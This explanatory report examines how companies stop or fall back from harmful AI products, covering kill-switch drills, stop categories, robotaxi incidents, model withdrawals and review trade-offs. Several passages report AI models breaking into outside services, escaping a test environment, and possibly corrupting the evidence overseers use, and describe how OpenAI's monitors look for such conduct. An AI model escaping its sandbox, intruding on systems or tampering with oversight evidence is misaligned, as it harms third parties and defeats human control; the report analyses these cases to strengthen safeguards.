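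### Drills and logs

A company that has never used its stop doesn't know whether it works. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, caused an outage in 2025 when it used an off switch on a type of rule for the first time. A basic drill would stop a harmless job without warning and measure the time from the order to the last output. A second drill would take the control service offline and check that the engines refuse requests. Both should sometimes happen at night, with whoever is on call, because an organisation's procedures can delay a stop longer than its software does.

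OpenAI has described more testing of its monitors than of its stop. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) covers tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming. The Hugging Face replay, one such test, showed that an alert would have reached the security team, but not how long the team would have taken to act on it. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room under different conditions. OpenAI also has not said how often it has used the system to end a job, or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

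Carlucci and colleagues suggest filling part of this gap by having companies regularly report the time between alert and intervention, along with other measures of how well their safeguards are working. The public would see only totals or redacted figures, because the details could help an attacker. A designated auditor would see everything in confidence.

After a stop, investigators need to know what the system did beforehand. They may be unable to reproduce a model's fault, so the original record matters more than it would for ordinary software. It should include who or what ordered the stop, when the order arrived and what the model last produced. The company should keep this record on separate machines, where the product can't alter it, since a responder in a hurry may wipe or restart the machines that failed. Control Room leaves the job's code running, which may let investigators examine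 its state after the stop.

### Is a central switch a weak point?

If Control Room goes down, whether through an error or sabotage, the engines deny all requests, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. A single fault or intruder can therefore halt all the research that depends on it, a risk OpenAI has accepted. But an attacker who disables Control Room can't use the outage to keep a dangerous job running.

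A silent fault would be worse than an outage. If a bug made Control Room approve a job that someone had stopped, the service would appear healthy, so the rule about failing closed would not apply. Drills might reveal the bug, and other safeguards might contain the job in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published nine days after the Control Room announcement, describes several layers of protection, including training models to behave well, isolating them in restricted environments, blocking some actions and monitoring the rest.

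Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, but Carlucci and colleagues give grounds for doubting that they always do, because the same pressures can weaken several safeguards at once. Over some months, busy staff who are tired of false alarms may grant more exceptions to an agent's access rules and remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything. Each decision looks sensible on its own, but together they can let a problem pass through every layer.

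People could also misuse the switch. An employee might stop a rival team's experiment, or an intruder might stop hundreds of jobs to hurt the company. These stops would be disruptive, but the company could usually restart the jobs. The power to mark a stopped job as permitted again is more dangerous, because it could let a harmful system run again. A company can therefore let many people stop a single job and far fewer restart one, and record the name of everyone who does either.

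A switch for a whole public product can do much more damage if the wrong person uses it, so a company might require two people to approve its use. Waiting for the second person delays the stop. If that person takes five minutes to answer the phone, five more people ask about chest pain before the stop begins, at the rate in the chatbot example.

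## When does the fallback itself cause harm?

A stop can hurt people even when it works as designed, because it leaves users, and sometimes bystanders, in whatever situation they were in when the product halted, such as halfway across a junction. Makers of industrial machines have to plan for this, and their standards distinguish several ways to stop.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' manual page *Stop Categories* applies them to a robot arm. A category 0 stop cuts the arm's power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the arm to rest under control and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop does the same but leaves the power on. Designers choose among these by assessing the risks of the particular machine, according to the equipment maker Schneider Electric.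 Cutting the power immediately is a poor choice for a crane that holds its load with an electromagnet, because the load would fall.

Suppose an AI agent is copying an online shop's 40,000 customer records to a new database in batches of 500, and the shop's website already looks customers up in the new one. The agent has finished 30 batches when a monitor reports that it is behaving oddly. In a category 0 stop, the company revokes the agent's access at once. The agent can do no more damage, but about 25,000 customers can't log in because the website finds no record of them. In a category 1 stop, the agent finishes or undoes the current batch and the website goes back to the old database before the company revokes the agent's access. In a category 2 stop, the agent pauses after the current batch but keeps its access, so it can continue once somebody has checked its work.

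Category 2 is convenient when someone has a question or suspects a false alarm. But according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, designers may use only categories 0 and 1 to shut a machine down when there is danger. Category 2 leaves the power on, so the machine can start moving again. An agent that still has valid credentials can also restart, through a bug or because an intruder has taken it over.

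Category 1 would often be best for the database, but the agent that has to tidy up may be what has gone wrong. The company can instead give the tidying to an ordinary program that it wrote and tested beforehand. Many databases can also group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so the database undoes an interrupted batch. A transaction can't undo a sent email or parcel, so the agent should leave such steps until last and keep a list of those it has taken. The tidying also needs a time limit. If it hasn't finished within, say, a minute, the company can cut the agent's access anyway and have staff repair the database.

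The order of shutdown steps can matter even more in a chemical plant. Perez notes that an abrupt stop can cause the release operators are trying to prevent, so trained staff shut the plant down in sequence.

### Cruise's pullover in October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

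The pullover was a safety feature. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), after a collision the software either moved the car out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on where the impact was, who was involved and how serious it seemed. In this crash, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car still. It estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so ordinary driving was unlikely to have revealed the problem.

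*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing from the investigators' reports. The car began to move again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. The dragging ended when a cruder fallback stopped the car after detecting that a wheel was slipping. Without that fallback, the dragging might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

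Engineers call the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces crash risk, and that other states may carry less risk. A car parked at the kerb is usually safer than one stopped in a traffic lane, but getting to the kerb requires driving, which is dangerous when somebody may be under the car. Koopman would have the car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision it detects.

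Software that repairs itself carries a similar risk. If an agent mistakes a slow network for a corrupted database and restores last night's backup, it erases today's orders. When a system can't tell what has gone wrong, the fallback that takes the fewest new actions is usually best.

Staying put can also cause problems, however. Robotaxis had repeatedly become stranded in San Francisco's traffic, and Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism could have encouraged Cruise's engineers to make cars clear the road quickly.

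### Waymo's stalled cars in December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo, Google's sister company, had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted the confirmation step out of caution when it had few cars on the road, and that the step had worked in smaller outages.

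This time too many cars sent requests at once. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm and that it suspended its ride service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo warns that the total includes stops in ordinary traffic, so it is a poor measure of the congestion its cars caused. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals successfully.

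*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another obstructed fire crews arriving at the substation where the outage had begun. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city's records show at least four such incidents. The city concedes that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

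A queue like this can grow quickly. Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has per car, so suppose a fleet has ten workers and each takes 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits long. If 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting as a precaution and together blocking the road. The next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

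Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might also have to release particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that handles every car separately.

The suspension did not clear the streets immediately, because the cars still had to park or return to a depot. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Under the old rule, the outage produced hundreds of separate requests about dead signals. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in these requests, and it can now mark a whole district as blacked out so that cars there send them less often.

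Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, China, had a similar failure on 31 March 2026, when more than a hundred froze at once. Caixin Global (2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. Police said nobody was hurt, although Gioino (2026) reported passengers were trapped for up to two hours, some on elevated roads. A traffic officer cited by GDN Online said the doors did open, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. Stopping in place can be dangerous when a hundred cars do it on busy roads, even if it is reasonable for one car on a quiet street.

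Companies should therefore test whether a fallback can handle all their users at once. In Anthropic's early figures, Fable 5 passed fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model. If a faulty classifier diverted every session, the weaker model would receive more than 20 times as many diverted sessions as usual and might fail under the load. A company that sends difficult cases to human reviewers is even less able to absorb a surge, because it can't hire and train more reviewers in an afternoon. It needs to decide beforehand which requests the reviewers will take first and what other users will get while they wait.

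### People who depend on the product

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its earlier models from ChatGPT. TechRound lists eight, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rolled back in April. This was a planned product launch, but it shows what can happen when a familiar model suddenly disappears. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some users complained the change disrupted their routines and others cancelled their subscriptions. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post that received 10,000 upvotes, from a user who said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Within a week OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers.

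*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and about 27% expressed an emotional attachment. Because the posts came from a protest, these percentages don't measure how common either kind of dependence is among ChatGPT's users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found signs of attachment more often in Japanese posts about the change (78.4%) than in English ones (38.2%).

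Replika, an AI companion app, provides better evidence of harm. In February 2023 its maker removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for all users without warning. Roughly half of the app's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treated the sudden change as a natural experiment, comparing what users wrote before and after it. Posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts on Replika's Reddit forum, according to a summary of the results in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). The update probably caused the rise, given the abrupt timing. But the study counted forum posts, not diagnoses, and distressed users may have posted more than others. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else, which the study calls identity discontinuity.

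*The GPT-4o Shock* recommends softening such changes with gradual rollouts, published schedules and a short period in which both models are available. None of these suits an emergency, since the first two take time and the third keeps the faulty model running. The company can still tell users what it has changed, which functions are missing and when it will next report. In the Friday night example, such a notice could also reach people who had already received the bad advice about chest pain and might still be sitting at home, whom a silent switch to a better model would not help.

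A fallback can harm people who have never heard of the model's provider, because other businesses build on the model. Imagine that a pharmacy's software uses a model to check each prescription for dangerous drug combinations. The provider detects a fault and fails closed, so the software gets no answer. If the programmer assumed that no answer meant no warning, the pharmacy's check fails open and the pharmacist's screen shows that the prescription is safe. The provider can't see how each customer's software handles a missing answer, so it should rehearse a shutdown with its largest customers in advance.

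### When stopping is still the better choice

These harms are often smaller than the harm of letting a dangerous product run. Perez describes the death of a man who got caught at the bottom of a station escalator in Massachusetts in February 2026. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed the stop button. A sudden stop can injure people on an escalator, but anyone can press the button because a fall is usually less harmful than what the stop prevents.

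Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. This suggests that harmful systems often keep running. It can't show that needless stops are rare, because the incidents come from a database of AI harms, where a product that someone switched off for no good reason would seldom appear.

How much harm a stop does depends largely on what it interrupts. In San Francisco, suspending new rides mainly inconvenienced people who had to find another way home, whereas the cars already on the road delayed an ambulance. A company that is unsure how serious a fault is can refuse new tasks at once and take a little longer to decide about those in progress. Most chatbots have almost nothing in progress, since each answer takes seconds, and their users can usually look elsewhere for help. Stopping them therefore does less harm than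 stopping most other AI products, and much less than stopping an agent halfway through a payroll run.

Users' distress at losing a model is a weaker reason to keep it running than it may seem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. If the model is harming people, waiting also gives more of them time to become attached. The company should still act carefully. A companion app that has to stop its model at two in the morning can display a crisis line number and let users read their old conversations.

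An immediate stop is hardest to justify when someone is relying on the product at that moment and has no substitute. For example, a blind person might be using an AI app to describe the traffic at an unfamiliar crossing. If the app has begun to misjudge distances, letting it continue is dangerous, but so is shutting it off while the person is in the middle of the road. The app should immediately warn the user that its descriptions are unreliable and connect them to a human helper if one is available. It should also not start guiding anyone else.

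## Who may trigger safe mode, and on how much evidence?

Whoever stops an AI product usually has to act before knowing whether the alarm is real. If the engineer switches off the chatbot's medical answers and the screenshots turn out to be fake, thousands of people needlessly lose a useful service. But if the screenshots are real, more people with chest pain will stay at home while the engineer waits for proof. A company can't rule out both mistakes, but it can choose in advance which one it would rather risk and who will decide whether to act.

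### How likely does the harm have to be?

A simple rule is to stop when the probability of real harm, multiplied by the size of that harm, is greater than the cost of stopping:

probability × harm > cost of stopping

Suppose a pause costs $10,000 in lost business and staff time, and prevents $1,000,000 in harm if the alarm is real. A 1% chance that the alarm is real is then enough to justify a pause ($10,000 / $1,000,000), so an engineer who is 95% sure that the alarm is false should still pause. On average, 19 out of 20 such pauses will be unnecessary, but the 20 together will cost $200,000 and prevent a $1,000,000 loss.

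The harm in this calculation includes only what a stop can still prevent. If half of it has already happened, the threshold doubles from 1% to 2%. The cost of stopping should include any harm the fallback does to users, as well as lost revenue. If users would bear nine tenths of the harm and the company considers only its own tenth, it will wait until the chance reaches 10% instead of 1%. This is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the people responsible for a product's revenue.

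The rule is hard to apply when the possible harm is enormous. If a disaster would cost $10 billion, a one-in-a-million chance of it justifies the same $10,000 pause, and nobody on call at night can tell one in a million from one in ten million. The calculation is more useful beforehand, for setting triggers that a tired person can apply. For the chatbot, the trigger might be a credible report of dangerous advice that the engineer can reproduce at least once in 20 tries.

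By mid-2025, the industry had not agreed on when the most serious AI incidents should trigger an emergency response. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI. They found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response, and recommended that developers define how staff should escalate a warning and rehearse the procedure.

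### What false alarms do to the sum

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which one is dangerous. It catches 99% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a typical day it raises about 100 false alarms and one real one, so each alert has about a 1% chance of being real. With the costs above, stopping for every alert would roughly break even, because the company would spend about $1 million a day on pauses to avoid about $1 million of harm. If the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of harmless sessions, stopping for every alert would cost about twice as much as it saved.

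A quick second check is better than ignoring the alerts, which would let the dangerous session do its damage. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert and correctly clears 90% of the false ones, about ten false alarms and one real one remain. Each remaining alert then has about a 9% chance of being real, and pausing for all 11 costs $110,000.

OpenAI automates much of this checking for its models in training. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or word fragment, it produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run a model, though this varies a lot between workloads.

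The company can also lower the cost of each stop by having the monitor pause only one session, as OpenAI does for long-running models. If that pause costs $10, a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same harm is enough to justify it.

Frequent false alarms also wear people down. At ten minutes each, 101 alerts take almost 17 hours, a full working day for two people, and only one alert matters. After a month, the reviewers have dismissed about 3,000 alerts, nearly always correctly, and may begin to skim. If skimming makes them miss three in ten real alerts, the company in this example loses an average of about $300,000 a day, far more than extra reviewers would cost.

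A false alarm causes a pause and also makes people respond less carefully to the next alert. A company can measure this effect by secretly adding test alerts with known answers to the reviewers' queue. If reviewers start missing the test alerts, the company should reduce the number of alerts or share them among more people.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026 OpenAI published a rule for staff who can't tell whether an alert is real. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

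The monitoring behind this rule covered training and tests in which OpenAI's more capable models used tools. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities, and it later extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. By November, it was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools.

OpenAI's rule shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to continue a training run, who have to show that nothing is wrong. Without the rule, someone who wants to stop the run has to persuade colleagues that something is wrong, and the run continues while they argue. If the teams think after half an hour that the alert is 90% likely to be false, they still have to pause, although those odds would normally be reason enough to carry on. The rule also gives researchers who want to keep their run going a reason to find the relevant logs quickly,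 because delay no longer works in their favour.

OpenAI doesn't say how certain "conclusively" requires staff to be. If they must be 99% sure there is no real breach, they will pause whenever the chance of one is above 1%, the same threshold as in the $10,000 example.

Staff may leave the activity running while they investigate, but whether that is wise depends on how fast the harm builds up. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent is doing $1,000,000 of damage evenly over ten hours. Waiting half an hour adds $50,000 of damage if the alert is real, or $500 on average, so staff should investigate first to avoid an unnecessary $10,000 pause. If the agent could do all the damage in five minutes, they should pause first. The 30 minutes start only after an alert is raised, which OpenAI aims to do within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up the activity, so a response that meets both targets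 could still take an hour.

Investigating a real breach can cost much more than a pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, August 2026) reports experts' estimate that OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. Even at the lower figure, a 1% chance of preventing another such investigation would justify a pause costing $40,000. This calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face and the four other services that Forlini says the models broke into, and the cost of OpenAI pausing some of its training for two weeks.

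The published rule makes three teams jointly responsible for pausing. It doesn't specify which team should act if the others don't, or who decides when the researchers think an alert is false and the security team disagrees.

### The run that did not stop

About a month later, on 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI got past the limits of its test environment, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). A person was reviewing the monitoring alert within 18 minutes. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued until someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV quotes OpenAI as saying the failure had led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

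If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. Slow detection was not the problem.

OpenAI hasn't explained the confusion in detail, but it might arise when reviewers who expect an automatic stop take its absence as a sign that the run is safe, or assume that a colleague has decided to let it continue. The automatic stop can then make people slower to act, because they believe the decision has already been made.

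Each alert should have one named owner with the authority to stop the activity and a duty to do so by a set time. The instructions should also cover what to do if the automatic stop fails. For example, if a run is still going five minutes after the alert, the alert's owner stops it by hand immediately, and engineers can investigate afterwards why the automatic stop didn't work.

OpenAI's later Control Room doesn't remove the need for an owner, because it acts only after a person or a monitor orders a stop.

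After the September breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use of its models. Exame reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI might have paused them even if someone had stopped the run at once, so it would be unfair to blame the whole pause on the delay.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez's finding that nobody stopped the AI system in about 80% of incidents comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. He started with 1,480 reports and set aside 80 to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the other 1,400 by what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Neither model saw the other's answers, and Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had set in advance. He excluded 187 incidents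 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

The system was stopped in only 241 of these cases. Companies stopped 76 systems by their own decision, government agencies stopped 58, courts 41, and infrastructure providers, such as cloud companies, 34. Only 32 were stopped by a technical cut-off, which is what people usually mean by a kill switch.

Perez did not classify a single incident as impossible to stop. Among the 972 without a stop, he found 340 in which somebody could have used an existing means of stopping the system and didn't. In the other 632, something was missing:

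| What was missing | All 632 incidents | Physical harm | Agentic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal or institutional authority | 506 | 13 | 5 |
| Technical means | 126 | 51 | 30 |

The last two columns overlap, since an autonomous vehicle that injures someone belongs in both. They also show the opposite of the overall result. Most of the incidents in which authority was missing involved harms such as fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring. One example is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, but neither the courts that heard challenges nor anyone else halted it.

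Eighteen of the 51 physical harms involved chatbots or other conversational systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Perez classifies these systems as lacking a technical way to stop the harm, so giving an engineer clear authority would not have been enough. The companies would also have needed a way to recognise the dangerous conversations.

The 506 figure is less certain than the overall pattern. The study classifies harm from fake media on online platforms as a gap in the law, although Perez accepts that nobody can reliably screen such material in advance. A reader who gave that limitation more weight would classify many of these gaps as technical. Missing legal authority often means that an outsider could not legally compel a stop, which is weak evidence about whether a company's own staff were allowed to stop the system. The 340 unused stops are closer to what happened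 at OpenAI in September.

Some of the classifications were also difficult. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to look low when most cases have the same answer, as they do here. There is no agreement figure for the choice between missing authority and missing technology.

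Two models can also make the same mistake. When Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, he changed the classification of five. It is hard even for a careful reader to distinguish stopping a system from withdrawing it too late. The study counts Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after a fatal crash as a stop, but not a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child.

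The database probably understates how often people stop harmful systems. If an engineer switches off a faulty product before it hurts anyone, newspapers may have nothing to report.

### Who should hold the switch?

A company can give the power to stop to several people at once, with different limits:

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suitable power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | The first person to notice can act | Everyone may leave it to someone else | Stop a single job or session |
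| On-call engineer | Available at night and knows the system | May fear blame for an expensive mistake | Stop a feature or start a rollback |
| Safety officer | Can be independent of the product's revenue | May be hard to reach or lack technical detail | Stop a product, even if its managers object |
| Executives | Can weigh effects across the company | Slow, and under commercial pressure | Keep a product offline for weeks |
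| Automatic monitor | Acts within seconds at any hour | Misses context and raises false alarms | Pause a narrow activity until a person checks |

Giving everyone the power to stop a job doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. In the escalator death that Perez describes, two passers-by briefly pulled at the trapped man, but neither pressed the marked stop button beside him. A company can let every employee stop a job and still make one person on each shift responsible for doing so.

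The person who triggers safe mode is usually the on-call engineer, who needs to know that an honest mistake won't count against them. An engineer who expects to be blamed for a false alarm but not for waiting will wait. Managers can make the choice easier by reviewing decisions to keep the product running normally as closely as decisions to trigger safe mode.

Executives should approve the triggers in advance, but requiring their permission during an incident gives the product more time to do harm. When a large stop needs a second person's approval, a time limit can keep that requirement from blocking it. The engineer might call the safety officer before taking the whole chatbot offline, and go ahead alone if the officer doesn't answer within five minutes. Uncertainty then leads to a pause, as in OpenAI's rule.

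An automatic monitor avoids these delays, but the system it watches may interfere with it. Perez warns that a capable agent can corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. A sudden gap in the monitor's records should therefore count as a reason to pause the system.

Sometimes an outsider notices a problem first. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion on its systems without knowing who was behind it, and Perez notes that OpenAI traced it to OpenAI's own agents four days later. Outsiders don't need control of a company's switch, which would invite abuse, but they do need a quick way to reach someone who has it. If a hospital sees three patients in one evening who delayed coming in because of the chatbot, its doctors should be able to call the on-call engineer directly. A general complaints form that nobody reads until Monday would be too slow. Governments can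 sometimes order a stop as well, but their legal powers to do so are a separate question.

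## Should an emergency change skip review or get a faster one?

An on-call engineer with the authority to change a product may still make it worse. In the Friday night example, the engineer could change the chatbot before phoning anyone. Phoning first would leave the chatbot giving bad advice for longer, but without a call, nobody else would look at the change until it had reached every user.

### The case for bypass

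Waiting for review is harmful when a fault hurts more people every hour. If 60 people an hour ask the chatbot about chest pain, a 24-hour review means another 1,440 get an answer from the faulty model. The review would have to prevent something very bad to justify that delay.

Early in an incident, a reviewer also has little evidence to judge. Ten minutes after the first complaint, the reviewer would have the same few screenshots as the engineer. It takes hours to learn how many people have received the advice or whether it also appears in other languages, and staff can find this out just as well after switching off medical answers for the public.

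Deciding case by case takes longer still. Suppose 200 businesses build on the chatbot, and the company wants to check each one's safeguards before cutting off its access to medical answers. At 15 minutes each, the checks take 50 hours of staff time. Meanwhile the largest customers will ask for exemptions, and a reviewer who has to refuse them one at a time will probably give way to some. The company also has its own reasons to give way. O'Brien and colleagues say that reputational, financial and legal risks discourage developers from restricting a model, as does the fear that less careful competitors will get ahead.

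A blanket stop postpones these arguments until the danger is under control. OpenAI did this when it paused research runs after the Hugging Face break-in. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way for models to run code, and it gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to more secure systems. Teams could still lobby for an early restart, but their models weren't running in the meantime.

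Lobbying is easier when nobody knows who has the final say. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' published safety policies often leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%. In a company without clear authority, the most senior person on the call may decide the outcome of a hurried review, regardless of the evidence.

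### The case for expedited review

People make more mistakes when they are tired and in a hurry. Suppose the engineer writes a filter that blocks any answer containing both "chest pain" and "rest". It stops the bad advice, but it also blocks the right advice, which is to call an ambulance and rest until it arrives. The engineer, who has spent an hour looking at bad answers and has already decided that the filter works, might not notice. A colleague who asked to see a few of the blocked answers would probably notice within minutes, even without being a better engineer.

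An expedited review also leaves a record. To ask for approval, the engineer has to write down what the change does and why it is needed. If nobody else knows about the filter, Monday's scheduled update may overwrite it and bring the bad advice back.

A quick review risks becoming a formality. A colleague woken at two in the morning may approve whatever the engineer proposes, especially if the engineer is their only source of information about the problem. The review then delays the change and adds little beyond a record of the approval.

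### What a review costs and what it saves

A simple model with invented numbers can weigh the delay against the mistakes that a review prevents. The fault does 100 units of harm an hour until somebody changes the product, and a bad change costs 5,000 units. A full review takes 24 hours and catches 80% of bad changes. A fast review takes one hour and catches 50%. The expected cost of each option is:

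harm per hour × hours of review + chance of a bad change × share missed × 5,000

Suppose a rollback to a known-good version has a 1% chance of being a bad change, and a new fix has a 15% chance. With a fast review, the new fix causes an expected 475 units of harm: 100 from the delay and 375 (15% × 50% × 5,000) from bad fixes the review misses.

| Change | Harm per hour | No review | Fast review | Full review |
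|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 100 | 50 | 125 | 2,410 |
| New fix | 100 | 750 | 475 | 2,550 |
| Rollback | 2 | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| New fix | 2 | 750 | 377 | 198 |

If each hour of delay adds 100 units of loss, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to make a rollback at once but give a new fix a fast review. An hour's review of the rollback would add 100 units, while even a reviewer who caught every bad rollback would prevent only 50 on average. An hour's review of a new fix reduces the expected loss if it catches more than about 13% of bad fixes.

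When the fault does only 2 units of harm an hour, a new fix should go through full review, and even a rollback should get an hour's check.

Responders rarely know the exact rate of harm, but a rough estimate may be enough. With these figures, a fast review of a new fix leads to the least total harm whenever the rate is between about 10 and 375 units an hour, so an engineer with a rough estimate can usually choose it. For a rollback, skipping review leads to the least total harm at any rate above 25 units an hour.

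The model assumes that harm continues at a steady rate and that a good change ends it immediately. It also assumes that catching a bad fix adds no harm, although the engineer would then have to write another one. If that took three hours, it would add 300 units in the 7.5% of cases where a fast review catches a bad fix, or about 23 units on average, which is too little to change the ranking.

The assumed harm from a bad change matters more. If it were 50,000 units instead of 5,000, a fast review of the new fix would lead to almost the same total harm as a full review (3,850 units versus 3,900). The rollback would also need a fast review, because skipping review would lead to 500 units of harm, compared with 350 for an hour's check. A rollback that could lose customers' data should therefore not skip review just because rollbacks are usually safe.

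The model also leaves out people's incentives. If emergency changes can skip review, staff have a reason to call ordinary changes emergencies. Suppose they send ten new fixes a month through the emergency route, and eight are for faults doing only 2 units of harm an hour. For each of those eight, skipping review causes 552 more units of harm than a full review would, or 4,416 units a month in total.

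The table's most serious omission is the harm from lost service. A stop takes the product away, and a rollback may remove features that people need. This harm continues for as long as the fallback is in place, so it affects how long a company can reasonably spend reviewing the permanent fix.

### Reverting first to buy time

A rollback can skip review in an emergency only because the earlier version has already been reviewed, so the same rule should not cover a new fix written during the emergency.

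OpenAI requires a safety review before a model can advance from research to use inside the company, and another before release. A company could adopt such a rule but let a model return without review to a stage it has already passed.

This lets a team revert at once and then review the new fix properly. Suppose the rollback cuts the harm from 100 units an hour to 2, which is what users lose by going without the update's improvements. The expected harm from the rollback is 50 units, and the full review of the fix adds another 198. The total of 248 is about half the expected harm from releasing the new fix after a fast review.

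OpenAI followed a similar order with a model trained to work on long tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model, during limited internal use, failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. The model had not reached the public, so the pause was probably much less disruptive than withdrawing a popular product would have been.

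Reverting first works less well when the fallback does a lot of harm. Suppose there is no good earlier version, so the company has to switch medical answers off, and users lose 60 units' worth of help an hour. If the switch is as reliable as a rollback, stopping and then waiting for a full review of the fix leads to a total loss of 1,640 units, compared with 485 for a fast review. With the model's other figures unchanged, a full review is better than a fast one only if users lose less than about 10 units an hour under the fallback. A harmful fallback is therefore a reason to speed up the review but not to skip it, since skipping it would lead to a total loss of 800 units.

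In this example, the stop itself gains nothing if the fix is ready for review at once, since leaving the answers on during the one-hour review would result in a loss of 475 units. But engineers are often wrong about how soon a fix will be ready. If it takes five hours to write, the stop reduces the loss by 40 units in each of those hours.

A slow rollback causes a different problem, because the harm continues until it finishes. If the rollback takes a day, as it did for GPT-4o, 100 units of harm an hour add up to 2,400. Something else has to reduce the harm in the meantime. A new system prompt may do so, but it deserves a quick check even when a rollback is under way.

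### OpenAI's fast track

OpenAI has had a written procedure for expedited review since December 2023. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) dealt with catastrophic risks from the company's models. Ordinarily, the team that tested models for these risks reported monthly to a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. The group's chair passed each case to the chief executive or a delegate for a decision, which the board could reverse. If a severe risk developed rapidly, the testing team could ask the group to process its report urgently. The chair was also supposed to coordinate any immediate reaction with the company's leaders.

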